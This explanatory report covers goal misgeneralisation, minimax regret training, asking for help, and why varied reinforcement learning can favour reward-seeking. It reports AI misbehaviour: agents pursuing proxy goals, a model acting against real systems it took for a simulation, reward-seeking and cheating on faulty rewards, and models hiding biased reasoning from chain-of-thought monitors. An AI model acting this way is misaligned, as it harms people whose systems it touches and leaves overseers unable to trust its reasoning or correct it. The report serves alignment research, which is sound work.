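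They sort levels, which are versions of an environment, by whether they separate the intended goal from a proxy. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal. A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

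Standard training aims for the highest average score but in practice only gets within ε of it, where scores range from 0 to 1. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, training may produce an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment but falls more than βC short on the intended goal.

For example, suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is in the corner 99% of the time, and it scores 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.01 below a perfect score, so it passes if training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes, the mouse's average shortfall rises to 0.9.

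Minimax regret training considers the worst level instead of the average. It measures

regret = best possible score in a level − the agent's score in that level

The training then works as follows:

1. An adversary, a separate part of the training system, looks for levels in which the agent has high regret.
2. The agent trains on those levels.
3. As the agent improves on them, the adversary looks for its new weak points.
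4. Ideally, this continues until no level leaves the agent with more than a small regret ε.

Nobody has to tell the adversary that the mouse prefers corners. The mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary will supply mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

By Theorem 2, an agent within ε of the optimum for this training loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes the agent can see which level it is in, so it could in principle play every level perfectly, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore also on average. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short.

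The adversary looks for levels with high regret rather than low scores because some levels are impossible. If a wall surrounds the cheese, every mouse scores 0, so an adversary looking for low scores would choose that maze even though the mouse can't learn anything from it. That maze has zero regret because no mouse could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case score can still lead to the wrong goal when such levels exist.

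In tests in randomly generated grid worlds, agents trained on a fixed distribution of levels misgeneralised their goals. Agents trained with existing regret-based methods were more robust. They still sometimes pursued the proxy goal, but less often when the method was more advanced. These failures do not contradict Theorem 2, because current methods do not always reach the optimum it assumes.

The guarantee is harder to obtain for agents like those in the 2026 incidents, which couldn't see whether a system was real. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases, but only relative to the lowest worst-case regret any single policy can achieve. In the example of acting or asking, asking has a regret of 8 if the target is simulated, and acting has a regret of 92 if it is real. Worst-case regret is lowest, at 7.36, when the agent acts 8% of the time. That agent would ask in 92% of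 cases even if real targets were extremely rare, making it almost as cautious as the pessimist.

Training also has to reward the intended goal correctly in the levels that the adversary finds. In the earlier example, an AI checks code for an engineer who misses subtle bugs in 50 of 1,000 programs. In ordinary training, an honest checker loses 5% of the reward because it contradicts the engineer about those programs. A regret-seeking adversary that relied on the engineer's judgements would pick those 50 programs, because the honest checker scores worst on them. The checker would then earn no reward until it learned to repeat the engineer's mistakes.

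### Asking for help

Sometimes every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, so developers cannot train on the difference. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for the best action, with a penalty for asking.

This approach depends on the agent recognising that its situation is unfamiliar. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as part of the simulation it was used to, so it might have seen no reason to ask. Someone also has to be available to answer, which is hard to arrange when an agent works alone for 34 hours. Other parts of training can also discourage asking. For example, Anthropic's training of the released Mythos 5 penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

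### What varied training favours

Training on more kinds of task makes it harder for an agent to rely on a proxy that works in only some of them, but it may favour one that works in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

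The replicator equation, a model from population genetics, helps explain why. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to forecast how reinforcement learning will change a language model's behaviour. Under this equation, a behaviour spreads faster the more common it already is and the more its reward exceeds the average.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a training run has 1,000 updates, split equally among different kinds of task, and that each update multiplies the weight of a rewarded strategy by about 1.01. A trick that works on one kind of task gains weight only from updates on that kind, while seeking reward gains weight from every update. The trick starts with 1,000 times as much weight as seeking reward.

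| Kinds of task | Updates that favour the trick | Updates that favour seeking reward | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Trick, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | Trick, by 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Seeking reward, by 8 to 1 |

*Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however rare it is at the start. A reader's comment on the post adds the condition that reward-seeking must transfer between tasks more easily than the model can learn each task's specific skills. The table assumes perfect transfer.

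Variety in training tasks favours both reward-seeking and doing what the developers intended over narrow tricks, because both work across tasks. The argument above therefore does not show that variety must produce reward-seeking. Reward-seeking earns more reward if some tasks reward cheating. If the rewards are always right, the two strategies earn the same, and other features of training determine which one the system learns.

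Anthropic's experience supports this distinction. Additional alignment tasks reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic found evidence that such tasks can also substantially reduce reward-seeking. The tasks added variety, but they also changed which behaviour earned reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise found that changes to the reward function accurately predicted the suppression of misbehaviour. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning also helped forecast the outcome, but it could change dramatically during training, so forecasts were better when they included how well the behaviour was rewarded.

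Reward-seeking also does not always increase during reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test that Højmark and colleagues had used on o3, using snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. A single negative result on a different model does not overturn the finding for o3, but it suggests that the details of training matter.

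### Which repairs work together

The repairs to the boundary work well together. A written scope defines what the agent may do and gives the monitor something to check against. Isolation limits the damage if the scope and the monitor both fail, and a working exit makes the agent less likely to test the isolation.

Training on separating situations is much safer when the rewards are correct, because an adversary searching for regret would otherwise pick situations where the grader makes mistakes. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as rewards for cheating and broken tasks. It reinstated the flagged environments only once they were fixed. Some faults still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

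Isolating an agent can conflict with giving it an accurate picture of its environment. If an agent trains only in sealed environments where it may attack everything it can reach, it has no reason to distinguish the systems it can reach from those it is permitted to attack. Developers could keep the environment sealed but place some simulated systems out of scope and penalise attacks on them. The agent would then have to learn the limits of its task even though none of the systems was real.

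Monitoring can also conflict with training. If developers penalise biased reasoning whenever it appears in a model's chain of thought, the model may learn to hide the reasoning without giving up the bias. Anthropic tries not to train on chains of thought for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It also added a monitor to its training environments, modified to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.
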